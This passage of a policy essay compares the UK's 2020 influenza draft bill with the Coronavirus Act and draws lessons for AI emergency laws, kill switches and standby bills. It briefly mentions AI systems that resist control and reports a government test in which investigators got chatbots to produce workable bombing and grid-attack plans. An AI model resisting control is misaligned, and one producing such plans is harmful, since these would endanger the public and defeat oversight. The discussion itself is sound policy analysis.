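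The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is the draft of 21 January 2020, the day the World Health Organization issued its first situation report on the new virus, according to NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts. The draft has 22 clauses and seven schedules, and it looks nearly finished. The cover already includes a declaration that the bill complies with human rights law, with a blank for the minister's name. But the drafters' reference codes are still beside the clause headings, and square brackets suggest that nobody had settled where the clause on registering nurses would apply.

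### Nine weeks from draft to statute

Officials decided early to use the flu bill as a starting point. In a paper since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they told COBR, the government's crisis committee, that COVID-19 was medically distinct from influenza but that the legal requirements of a widespread outbreak were "not fundamentally distinct". They told departments to use existing powers where possible and warned that legislating in haste was controversial in Parliament. Northern Ireland's registration service was studying the draft by 10 February 2020, the date of its *Briefing from General Register Office (NISRA) titled Draft UK Pandemic Influenza Bill*, which the Inquiry published in 2024.

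In *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office paper of 9 March, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) explained to ministers how the conversion worked. Each department reconsidered measures it had rejected for influenza and considered what else a bad coronavirus outbreak might require. A measure could go into the bill only if it was necessary to prevent significant harm and needed primary legislation (an Act of Parliament rather than rules made by ministers).

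Small measures could pass these tests because the alternative was slow. NHS pension rules discouraged some retired staff from returning to work, and ministers could have changed them by regulation. But that required a public consultation, which could not have finished by the week of 23 March, so the change went into the bill.

Some of the paper's notes on individual clauses show signs of being adapted from other text. The note on a Treasury clause still refers to a "pandemic influenza emergency period". The note on statutory sick pay, which officials expected to cost about £2.9 billion, includes a paragraph about costs that someone evidently copied from a note on schools.

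Officials also used stored text from outside the flu bill. The environment department asked for food supply clauses it had from Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Clauses on video hearings had been in the Prisons and Courts Bill, and officials had shown them to the devolved governments in 2017.

The devolved governments had helped to plan the flu bill. Five of its clauses apply only to Northern Ireland and one only to Scotland. In March 2020, ministers from the devolved governments supported the coronavirus bill and secured control over when its powers would apply in areas they governed, such as health.

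Ministers introduced the bill on 19 March, and it received Royal Assent, the monarch's approval, on 25 March, six days before the officials' target. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) describes brief and poorly attended debates on an Act of more than 340 pages, after which Parliament went into recess for four weeks. The government had never published the flu draft, which critics later held against it, so few members can have seen any of the text before that week.

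Parliament made small changes to the bill. The Act has a section on doctors in Wales that is not in the UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill*, the version that ministers introduced. MPs also gained a Commons vote on the Act every six months, after criticism of the original plan to let it run for two years.

### What survived from the draft

The January draft had 22 clauses and seven schedules, while the *Coronavirus Act 2020* has 102 sections and 29 schedules. One of the draft's clauses only defined the emergency period, and the last five dealt with matters such as commencement and expiry. Judging by their headings, 14 of the other 16 clauses, which would have changed the law, reappear in the Act, along with all seven schedules.

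| Subject | January draft | Coronavirus Act | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering nurses and other health workers | Clause 2, Schedule 1 | Section 2, Schedule 1 | Separate sections added for doctors and social workers |
| Pharmacists in Northern Ireland | Clause 3, Schedule 2 | Section 5, Schedule 4 | Little change in headings |
| Mental health and mental capacity law | Clause 4, Schedules 3–5 | Section 10, Schedules 8–11 | Scotland added |
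| Negligence cover for health workers | Clauses 5–7 | Sections 11–13 | Little change in headings |
| Postponing NHS assessments for continuing care | Clause 8 | Section 14 | Little change in headings |
| Relaxing councils' care duties | Clause 9 | Section 15, Schedule 12 | Wales added; separate sections for Scotland |
| Registering deaths and authorising cremations | Clauses 10–12, Schedule 6 | Sections 18, 19 and 21, Schedule 13 | Scotland added |
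| Deaths in custody in Northern Ireland | Clause 13 | Section 32 | Little change in headings |
| Closing schools and childcare | Clause 14, Schedule 7 | Section 37, Schedule 16 | New section 38 lets ministers keep them open |
| Releasing prisoners early | Clauses 15–16 | None | Dropped |
| Signing Treasury documents | Clause 17 | Section 71 | Little change in headings |

Most of the inherited provisions deal with a pandemic's effects on public services. With many doctors ill, for example, one doctor rather than two could approve detaining a mental health patient. A doctor who had not treated a patient could certify that patient's death. Closing schools was the main measure in the draft that could slow an outbreak.

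Early release of prisoners was dropped from the bill, probably because ministers could do it without a new law. Moosavian and colleagues report that the Ministry of Justice set up a temporary release scheme under the existing Prison Rules. The ministry expected to release up to 4,000 people but had released only 209 by early July 2020.

The rest of the main part of the Act, about 69 sections, was not in the January draft. Ministers gained powers to ban gatherings, close premises, suspend port operations and detain potentially infectious people for screening. Parliament postponed elections, protected tenants from eviction and paid for sick leave from the first day. Section 76 gave the tax authority new functions. The scheme that paid furloughed workers' wages relied on that section and on the Treasury signing rule from the flu draft. Nobody drafting the flu bill seems to have expected the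 state to pay much of the workforce to stay at home.

### The lockdown rested on a different law

On 26 March, the day after the Act became law, ministers used a different statute, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to order people in England to stay at home. The 1984 Act gives ministers a standing emergency power to make regulations against infectious disease. Parliament had rewritten the relevant part in 2008, partly in response to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus.

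The regulations forbade anyone to leave home without a reasonable excuse, limited gatherings and closed many businesses. Ministers could make them under an urgent procedure, without Parliament first approving a draft, and amended them hundreds of times. Moosavian and colleagues find it extraordinary that the government turned at once to the 1984 Act even though its new statute covered much of the same ground, and suggest that familiarity may be part of the reason. Officials had used the 1984 Act since February, when they made regulations for detaining people who might carry the virus.

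Those February regulations had also shown the risks of writing rules in a hurry. In their paper, Hammond and Sweeney conceded that the regulations contained minor inconsistencies, which they blamed on the "extreme pace" of drafting and awkward powers in the 1984 Act. They also warned that a court might quash the regulations. Officials responded by putting similar powers into the new bill.

The Coronavirus Act mattered more outside England and Wales. Northern Ireland had no equivalent of the 1984 powers, and Scotland had equivalents only for international travel. The Act let both governments make the same kind of health regulations as ministers could make in England. *The Coronavirus Act Analysis* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2020) gives consistency across the United Kingdom as the reason. The usual description of the Act's lockdown powers as "little used" is therefore fairer for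 England than for the United Kingdom as a whole.

The 1984 Act was convenient for ministers but subjected them to weak scrutiny. A review of public health law published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) described the Act as a useful framework but reported "significant concerns" about parliamentary oversight and human rights. The Act let the government restrict almost everyone's movements before MPs had voted on the restrictions.

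### Why ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act

Britain also had the general emergency power in Part II of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry's report on political decision-making, sets out three conditions for using it. An emergency must have happened or be about to happen, regulations must be necessary because existing law is inadequate or too slow, and the need must be urgent. Regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

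Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, reports that the government thought these safeguards, above all the tests of necessity and urgency, made the Act unsuitable. Ministers could already close premises and restrict movement under the 1984 Act, so they would have struggled to argue that existing law was inadequate. Lawyers generally regard the emergency law as a last resort, although its explanatory notes list an epidemic as an example of an emergency.

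Moosavian and colleagues reject this explanation. They point out that Parliament had debated pandemic influenza when it passed the 2004 Act, and that no minister had claimed the necessity test prevented the government from using it. A legal adviser to the House of Commons reportedly considered the Act's powers "absolutely appropriate" for the emergency. One minister had objected that 30 days was too short. Moosavian and colleagues suspect that the government wanted to avoid closer oversight, including by the courts, which can strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights.

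Neither account is complete. The 2004 Act could not have replaced the whole Coronavirus Act, because regulations made under it may not alter criminal procedure, as the new rules on video hearings did. But that affected only a few sections. The motive Moosavian and colleagues suggest is plausible, since ministers chose regulations that could last six months over ones they would have had to renew every 30 days. The flu draft may have made the choice easier, because a government with a bill nearly ready can hardly argue that it has no time to ask Parliament to pass one.

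The choice also affected devolution, because regulations under the 2004 Act can cover the whole United Kingdom, whereas the devolved governments are responsible for health. The four nations made different lockdown rules, and Hallett found that the differences added to public confusion. She also called for a review of the 2004 Act, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

### How ministers could switch provisions on and off

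Drafters of a broad emergency law must expect some of its powers to prove unnecessary. The *Coronavirus Act 2020* dealt with this by letting ministers bring many of its provisions into force separately. Its commencement section put most of the Act into effect immediately but held back the provisions on mental health law, councils' care duties, death registration, food supply information and volunteering leave until ministers made regulations to start them. Ministers had to declare a threat to public health before anyone could use the powers over gatherings and infectious people.

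Ministers could also suspend a provision and revive it later. Hammond and Sweeney explained that this would help with further waves of infection, because an expired provision could return only through a new Act. The whole law had a two-year sunset clause, but ministers could end parts of it sooner or extend them by up to six months at a time. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, devolved ministers could switch provisions on or off for their own areas, or UK ministers could do so with their consent.

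The switches kept at least one unnecessary measure from doing harm. On 9 March officials still had not decided who would pay workers who took leave to volunteer in hospitals. The Act settled on unpaid leave with a compensation fund. Ministers never brought the leave into force, and they ended part of the provision early, in July 2021. Meanwhile, 750,000 people signed up for an NHS volunteer scheme within days, three times the number planned.

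Parliament had less control than ministers did. Every two months the health secretary had to report which provisions were in force and state that their status was "appropriate", which the Act did not define. The House of Lords had no vote, and the six-monthly Commons vote covered all the temporary provisions together. A member who objected to the police powers could therefore vote against them only by also voting to end provisions such as emergency registration for nurses.

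### What became of the police powers

Schedule 21 gave police and immigration officers power to take potentially infectious people to a screening site and keep them there for a limited time. The flu draft had included none of these powers. Officials predicted little controversy. They mentioned some sensational headlines about forced detention but judged most of the coverage sensible.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, reviewed the first cases under the coronavirus laws and published its findings in May 2020. It found that all 44 charges under the Act were wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged were potentially infectious. It also found that 12 of the 187 charges under the lockdown regulations were wrong.

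The police had used a power meant for sick people against people who were apparently just outdoors. They had received the Act and the regulations on consecutive days, and both dealt with where people could go. Moosavian and colleagues cite lawyers who complained of differences between the two, unclear guidance and inconsistent policing. The lack of time to train anyone in Schedule 21 may have been more to blame than its wording. A prepared draft can help with that only if officials also prepare the guidance and make sure that the people who must enforce the law have read it.

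### What the draft saved and what it missed

Ministers argued in October 2020 that the flu bill had given them proposals they could "rapidly" tailor to the new disease. The comparison of the texts supports this for health and social care. Adjusting mental health law for three parts of the United Kingdom takes close work on several old statutes, and by January officials had found the gaps and drafted provisions to fill them. They also had contacts in other departments and had talked to the devolved governments. If they had started from nothing in February, they would have had to do all this while the same departments were dealing with the outbreak.

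Nobody can say how many weeks the draft saved. Officials took more than three years after Cygnus to produce 22 clauses, then produced a further 80 sections in nine weeks, so governments can evidently draft very fast when they have to. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, because some of the extra sections also came from stored bills, and Moosavian and colleagues call the finished Act's contents "shabbily drafted". Still, having a short draft ready did not prevent a rush to complete the longer bill. Ministers used whatever time they gained to meet their own deadline, and Parliament still had only a week.

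The draft's biggest omission was a serious plan to stop the disease from spreading. It was meant to help hospitals, schools and mortuaries get through an expected wave of illness. A speaker in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* quoted Hallett's earlier finding that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". In England this gap mattered little, because the 1984 Act already gave ministers most of the powers they wanted. If they had relied on the flu bill alone, they could have closed schools but not pubs.

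In *Sixth Witness Statement of Sir Christopher Stephen Wormald*, Wormald (2023) defended, on behalf of the health department, the choice to plan for influenza. He argued that respiratory diseases have much in common and that the department's worst case for influenza assumed more deaths than COVID-19 caused. A plan based on the earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, might have suited COVID-19 less well. Both caused fairly small outbreaks that health services could contain by isolating patients, and officials had seen little evidence that people without symptoms spread them. COVID-19 is also caused by a coronavirus, but it spread more like influenza.

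Wormald has a good point about the virus, but the more serious mistake was to prepare for only one kind of government response. The draft was based on the assumption that little could be done to prevent widespread infection, so it would have been just as incomplete in a severe influenza pandemic if ministers had decided to impose a lockdown.

Britain has since begun to prepare more broadly. A ministerial statement of 25 March 2026 announced a new pandemic strategy that draws on the inquiry and on Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest non-military exercise (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* reports that officials are drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill".

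### Drafting for the wrong AI incident

An AI emergency law could also be written for the wrong emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, mainly covers systems that resist control or do something their developers did not intend. If the first real emergency involved a model that followed someone's instructions to help attack a water supply, much of the text would still work. Congress could keep the rules on who signs an order, how a company complies and how it appeals, just as Parliament kept the clauses on nurses and death certificates.

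The trigger in an AI bill would be harder to adapt. Officials could change "influenza" to "coronavirus" without much argument, because everyone could see that a pandemic had begun and a laboratory could identify the virus. In an AI emergency, people may disagree about whether a model caused the harm, or whether its developer intended what it did. If the trigger was written for loss of control and the emergency was deliberate misuse, legislators would have to rewrite the most contested part of the law while the attack continued.

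AI incidents may also differ from one another more than influenza differs from COVID-19. Both diseases fill hospitals and keep staff at home, and closing schools reduces contact between children whichever virus is spreading. No single measure is as widely useful against dangerous AI, because dealing with downloaded copies of a model requires different powers from dealing with a hosted one. A draft bill that contained only one of these powers could be useless in an incident that required the other.

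Britain also had two advantages that drafters of AI emergency legislation should not count on. It had nine weeks between the January draft and the Coronavirus Act, while an AI-assisted cyberattack could do its damage in a weekend. It also had the 1984 Act, which supplied the lockdown powers that the flu bill lacked. In June 2026, the United States had only an export letter of doubtful legality to fall back on. A legislature with so little to fall back on has more reason to include powers for several kinds of incident, each of which can be activated separately, even though some will probably never be used.

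Adapting a draft during a crisis can also make it too narrow. The *Coronavirus Act 2020* defines "coronavirus" as SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, so its powers would not have covered a different coronavirus. New AI models appear far more often than new pandemics. If an emergency law named the model that caused the crisis, a developer could release a successor within weeks, and the law would give officials no power over it.

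## Should governments enact emergency powers now or keep a bill in reserve?

When COVID-19 reached Britain, ministers already had emergency powers under the 1984 public health law and a standby bill for influenza. A government preparing for an AI emergency has to decide how much of its law to enact in advance and how much to keep in reserve. An enacted power is available on the first day of a crisis, but officials could also misuse it when there is no crisis. A standby bill avoids that risk while it is in reserve, but officials can't use its powers until the legislature passes it.

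### The case for enacting powers now

*Preparing for AI security incidents*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in September 2025, argued for new emergency powers in Britain. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre concluded that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and depended on "imperfect and fragile" voluntary commitments from AI companies. The proposed powers would let ministers obtain information from the companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. The Centre also wants companies to report serious incidents and the government to test the national response regularly with leading AI companies. It modelled the scheme on Britain's approach to biological security.

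A standby bill can't replace the reporting duty. If the duty exists only in an unpassed bill, ministers may not learn that a crisis has begun until the harm is public, and by then they have lost much of the time that the bill could have saved. TIME, which saw the report before publication, suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction could adopt the proposals. Most governments have limited jurisdiction because the leading developers are abroad, so restricting access at home may be the most that a minister can order.

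Wilkinson and colleagues similarly propose that governments in general have contingency powers that take effect automatically when a predefined trigger is met. Officials could then demand data quickly on reasonable grounds, temporarily restrict a company's operations, and open channels to other governments and bodies such as Interpol. Courts would set limits and strict transparency rules would apply, so that governments could act quickly while remaining democratically accountable.

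Automatic activation removes the decision that officials could most easily abuse, but it needs a measurable trigger, and researchers at RAND found no clear thresholds for loss of control. It suits duties to share information much better than shutdowns, because a false alarm would do less harm. Handing over a company's logs by mistake might take some engineers an afternoon, while shutting down a model that hospitals use could harm patients.

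Ted Lieu argues for acting now because an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedures. The June export controls support his view, but they also show that a government can act without an AI emergency law. Officials who feel they must act will look for the broadest statute they already have, and the affected company gets whatever safeguards that statute provides.

### Powers that outlast their cause

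Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes for the Cato Institute, thinks the greater danger is that officials will act too readily. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), he warns that concern about catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs.

Much of the disagreement is about letting officials act before any harm occurs. They need this power to guard against an engineered pathogen, and would use it based on a finding about what a model can do. But if no disaster follows, nobody can easily show whether the order prevented one or was unnecessary, so officials could be wrong many times without anyone being able to prove it. They may also have other motives. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has already described export controls as a suitable way to keep AI companies in line, which sounds more like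 discipline than emergency response.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Better drafting can settle who decides and what an order covers. It is harder to define when a shutdown is justified, and a legislature that cannot do so in calm conditions is unlikely to do better during an attack.

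General research on emergency powers gives Frazier some support. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) describes how leaders are tempted to exploit or invent crises, and notes that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not the Constitution. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many of these powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

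The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how emergency powers can outlast the crisis that prompted them. Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to powers that Congress has placed in many other statutes. The declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it simply by issuing a notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency forty years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote. Donald Trump did so in 2019, when both houses voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border, and the House failed to override him.

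An expiry date achieves little if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Somin and Braver propose short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

This history is weaker evidence for standby bills than it may appear. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, an essay by Michael McConnell (2026), dates the modern growth of executive power to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Powers enacted after a crisis can also last. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks. It attached sunset clauses to some of the powers, then made most of those permanent in 2006. Once passed, a standby bill is ordinary law, and frightened legislators may be less careful about how it ends than they would have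 been a year earlier.

### Setting the limits in calm times

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman argued that after each terrorist attack, politicians compete to look tough, the laws become harsher, and nobody wants to be responsible for repealing them before the next attack. He wanted the country to agree on the rules beforehand and give the executive real but very temporary powers.

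Under Ackerman's scheme, the president could act alone for a week or two while Congress met. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require a 60 per cent vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". The government can easily win approval at first, when speed matters and the facts are unclear, but a fairly small minority can end the emergency later.

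His argument favours enacting something now, though he most wants the limits on emergency powers in place. Legislators who write those limits before a crisis don't know which party will hold the powers when one comes or which company will receive the order, so both sides have a reason to write terms they could accept if they lost out.

Ackerman's scheme would need changes for AI. A later Congress could rewrite an ordinary statute by simple majority if the president agreed, so the escalator would be secure only if it were written into a constitution. Ackerman also assumed that public alarm would outlast the danger, but an AI danger will sometimes last longer than the alarm. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is as dangerous in the eighth month as in the first, unless its developer has fixed it, and a minority of legislators could by then have ended the restriction by blocking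 its renewal. Drafters could treat the final months of an emergency order as a deadline for passing permanent rules, so that emergency powers don't become a substitute for ordinary regulation.

### Bernie Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed. Expecting to be called an alarmist, Sanders said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

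His emergency includes the possible loss of millions of jobs, threats to privacy and democracy, harm to children's emotional well-being, and human extinction. Two days earlier, the policy analyst Karen Kornbluh had also announced that the AI emergency had arrived. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites more specific evidence, including a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. President Trump, who could declare an emergency with legal force, had meanwhile said in China, according to Kornbluh, that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

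Chinese officials use the idea more narrowly. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as things to monitor and prevent. Such an incident has a beginning and can end, whereas the condition Sanders describes could last for decades.

People can reasonably use "emergency" for both a general condition and a specific event, but a statute has to distinguish them. If the term covers a general condition, a power that depends on an emergency may never lapse. An official who shares Sanders's view could use the power on the day it became law, while one who shares Trump's might refuse to use it even during an attack. Drafters who want the power to depend on events have to describe those events.

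Sanders's remedies are also not emergency measures in the usual sense. He wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which are lasting policies that call for ordinary debate. His bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that he plans to reintroduce it in 2027, when his Democratic allies will control both houses.

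### The case for a standby bill

Supporters of a measure that cannot pass today can still draft it carefully, since drafting requires lawyers and technical advice but not a majority. They can settle definitions, appeals and penalties while opponents have no reason to fight over each clause. Wilkinson and colleagues see the same advantage in drafting treaties early. Governments can work out a text at low cost and postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each gives up, until they decide whether to bring it into force.

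They set three conditions for a text of this kind. The drafters must fix its scope, main duties and approach to compliance in advance. They should build it from modules, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. Those who carry it out should be able to rely on existing enforcement bodies. A national standby bill would benefit from meeting the same conditions, especially the use of modules, since Parliament in 2020 kept most of the influenza draft and added about 80 sections to it.

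A standby bill also meets Frazier's main objection, because officials cannot use its powers until legislators have examined a particular emergency and voted. At that point, legislators can drop any provisions the emergency does not call for. Where people distrust the present government, this may be the only form of preparation they find acceptable.

The weakness of a reserve bill is that the legislature must still be able to meet and then agree to pass it. In August 1939, the British Parliament took a single day to pass the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which had been prepared in advance. But the government had a majority, and almost everyone expected war. In an AI emergency, members may spend the first days arguing about whether a model caused the damage.

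The American position will be harder from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who can veto its bills. If Congress waits until a crisis to offer him a new power with strict limits, he can ask for the power without the limits, and members who refuse will be voting against emergency action during an emergency. In a calm year they could refuse with much less at stake.

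An attack could also make it difficult for legislators to meet. If a cyberattack disabled communications in a state capital, a finished bill would be of little use until members could assemble and vote. Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) covers part of this problem. It examines the provisions in state constitutions for keeping government running, as well as what powers state legislatures might need after an AI emergency and for how long.

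In a 2026 column in The Progressive, a university student calls for both "prepared legislation on the shelf", ready for when it becomes politically possible to pass, and legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. These are compatible because the government would use the enacted authority in the first hours, while the legislature would take up the prepared bill in the following weeks, after it has had time to learn what happened.

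### What a British commission recommended for pandemics

The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers reached much the same conclusion about disease emergencies. It started in 2022 and compared British law with that of ten other jurisdictions. Sir Jack Beatson, a former Court of Appeal judge, chaired it, and the other members included law professors, barristers, a former chief medical officer for Wales, and the directors of the Hansard Society and the Institute for Government, which study Parliament and government.

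Its first recommendation is that governments maintain a standing legal framework, adopted outside any emergency, that can deal with various health threats. They should also be ready to add primary legislation once an emergency occurs, because no framework will anticipate everything. The members were chiefly concerned with the rule of law and parliamentary control of ministers. They preferred a standing framework to leaving ministers without powers until Parliament votes, partly because Parliament has little chance to examine a bill it passes in the middle of a crisis.

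They wanted the framework to be stricter than the one Britain used in 2020. Ministers could make urgent rules without a prior vote only while a declaration of an "urgent health situation" was in effect, and the declaration would work as follows:

- The minister consults the chief medical officer and concludes that a disease or contaminant is, or may be, a danger to health, and that urgent rules are necessary.
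- Parliament sees the medical advice and a report justifying the declaration.
- Parliament votes on the declaration in advance or, if that is impracticable, within 14 days. If members are away and the vote would otherwise come more than 21 days after the declaration, the Speaker recalls them, by video if necessary.
- The declaration expires after two months unless Parliament debates it and votes to renew it. The minister must revoke it sooner if the conditions no longer hold.

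Any rules made under the urgent procedure would also expire after two months. The votes need only a simple majority, which a British government usually has, so this is a weaker check than Ackerman's escalator, though it requires ministers to explain themselves every two months. In an urgent case, ministers could still restrict people's movements before MPs voted, as they did in 2020, but the vote would normally have to follow within 14 days instead of 28.

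Britain's preparations for war in 1939 also combined the two approaches. Mason argues that officials could not have designed or carried out that year's War Book without existing emergency powers and a continuous series of War Books going back to 1911. Parliament then added to those powers in August by passing the Act that had been prepared in advance.

### Whether the combination suits AI

Most of the Commission's procedure would carry over easily because it doesn't depend on understanding how a model works. A minister could declare an urgent AI situation, publish the technical advice behind it and obtain Parliament's approval within 14 days, and the declaration would lapse after two months.

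The adviser is harder to replace. A chief medical officer has a long-established office and a profession that broadly agrees on what an outbreak is. Wilkinson and colleagues would give the role to national AI safety institutes, which already test models and have agreements with leading developers. The American equivalent, inside the Commerce Department, has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh also notes that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. An American adviser who told the president that there was no emergency might soon be fired, so the United States would have to rely more on courts and expiry dates.

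A larger difference is that less is known about how to contain an AI emergency. Public health officials have long experience of isolating patients and closing premises, and those measures slow many infections, including new ones. Nobody has comparable experience with AI, and even a shutdown may leave downloaded copies running. A legislature that tried to write a complete set of powers now would be guessing. Narrow powers could repeat the mistake of the influenza bill, and powers broad enough to avoid that would come close to the blank cheque that Somin and Braver describe.

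Some of this ignorance may be temporary. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technical, health and security agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, similar to the biosafety levels laboratories already use. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the agencies succeeded, an emergency law could refer to a level instead of an official's sense of danger. Bureau of AI advises companies to base their own escalation rules on signals they can observe, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Such a signal doesn't prove that anyone is in danger, so it would be a good reason to require a report but not to shut down a service.

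The poor state of knowledge is therefore a reason to postpone only some of the powers. A legislature could now enact those that are useful in almost any incident and easy to reverse. These include powers to require companies to report incidents, answer officials' questions, and preserve a model's weights and logs. A power to suspend a hosted model for a week or two probably belongs with them, provided the company gets a fast court hearing and the legislature must approve any extension.

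The standby bill could hold the measures that do more damage if officials are wrong, or whose best form depends on the event. Long restrictions on AI development and powers over people who run downloaded models are obvious examples. Closing datacentres is a harder case because it could be the only measure that works against a downloaded model on the first day, but it would also cut off unrelated customers. It might be worth enacting a power to close one site for a few days now and leaving anything wider in the bill.

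This division would do little good if officials could ignore it. As long as the Commerce Department can suspend a model with an export letter, an official in a hurry will find that more convenient than a new power with a hearing and an expiry date. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a commercial model on emergency grounds.

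## Who should write the draft, and whose text is used when a crisis comes?

A legislature under pressure may pass whatever text is ready, so it matters who prepared it. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay for people who campaign on AI risk, gabsherm argues that existing proposals, established relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". The essay's examples are the American bank rescue of 2008, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. As gabsherm concedes, the successful text in all three cases came from inside government.

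### The Treasury's memo and its three-page bill

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, US Treasury officials began planning for something worse. Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, two advisers to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, wrote a memo that became known as "Break the Glass". According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took them to present the plan to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, in April. Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen versions and offered four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee.

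All four options needed a new law, and Swagel could not imagine Congress passing one while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, give another reason for waiting in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*. They feared that asking Congress for emergency powers and being refused could set off the collapse they wanted to prevent.

The bill came in September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Paulson told his staff that Congress must explicitly approve any large intervention, and he refused to look for a loophole in an existing housing statute. Swagel writes that the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets on 20 September, though Jester and colleagues date it to 18 September. gabsherm's essay confuses this bill with the memo when it describes the three pages as drafted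 months before the crisis. The Treasury had done much of its thinking in advance, but it wrote the bill in a few days.

The haste showed in one clause, which said that the Secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law". Congress responded with several layers of oversight, including a special inspector general and a congressional panel. Swagel later called the sparse text a communications mistake. Members also introduced a fault when they tried to prevent "unjust enrichment" by barring the Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid. This discouraged investors from buying the banks' bad assets early, although such purchases would have helped. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, then passed an amended version on 3 October.

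The Act defined "troubled assets" in two ways. The first covered mortgages and securities based on them. The second covered "any other financial instrument" that the Secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman, thought it necessary to buy for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases and wanted the Treasury to have broad authority.

The Treasury needed that authority within days. It had more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities to price, and advisers said even a small test auction would probably have to wait until December. Shares in a bank are also financial instruments, so the Treasury could buy those instead. Each dollar put into a bank would also support $8 to $12 of lending, compared with the single dollar of assets it could buy. On 13 October the heads of the nine largest banks agreed to take the government's money. Davis Polk's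 *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, described the power behind this $250 billion programme as "extraordinary discretion". Paulson abandoned the asset purchases in November, and the Treasury later used the second definition to invest in the car industry.

Swagel denies that this was a bait and switch. He says Paulson sincerely meant to buy assets, and that a bill to put capital into banks would have won no Republican votes in the House. But according to Jester and colleagues, Paulson told President Bush before the final vote that a capital programme would probably be necessary. The broad definition may have saved the rescue, but it also let the Treasury do something the House would not knowingly have approved. An AI bill that lets officials take "any other measure" carries the same risk, and its drafters should expect officials to use those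 words to do something nobody mentioned in the debate.

### Outgoing officials in 1933

The Emergency Banking Act of 1933 shows how officials can pass prepared work to their successors. When Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March, most states had already closed or restricted their banks. Officials under his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had worked on remedies, but Hoover would not act without Roosevelt's public support, which Roosevelt declined to give. Hoover's Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, and several colleagues then stayed on temporarily to help the new administration. Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's chief lawyer, drafted much of the act.

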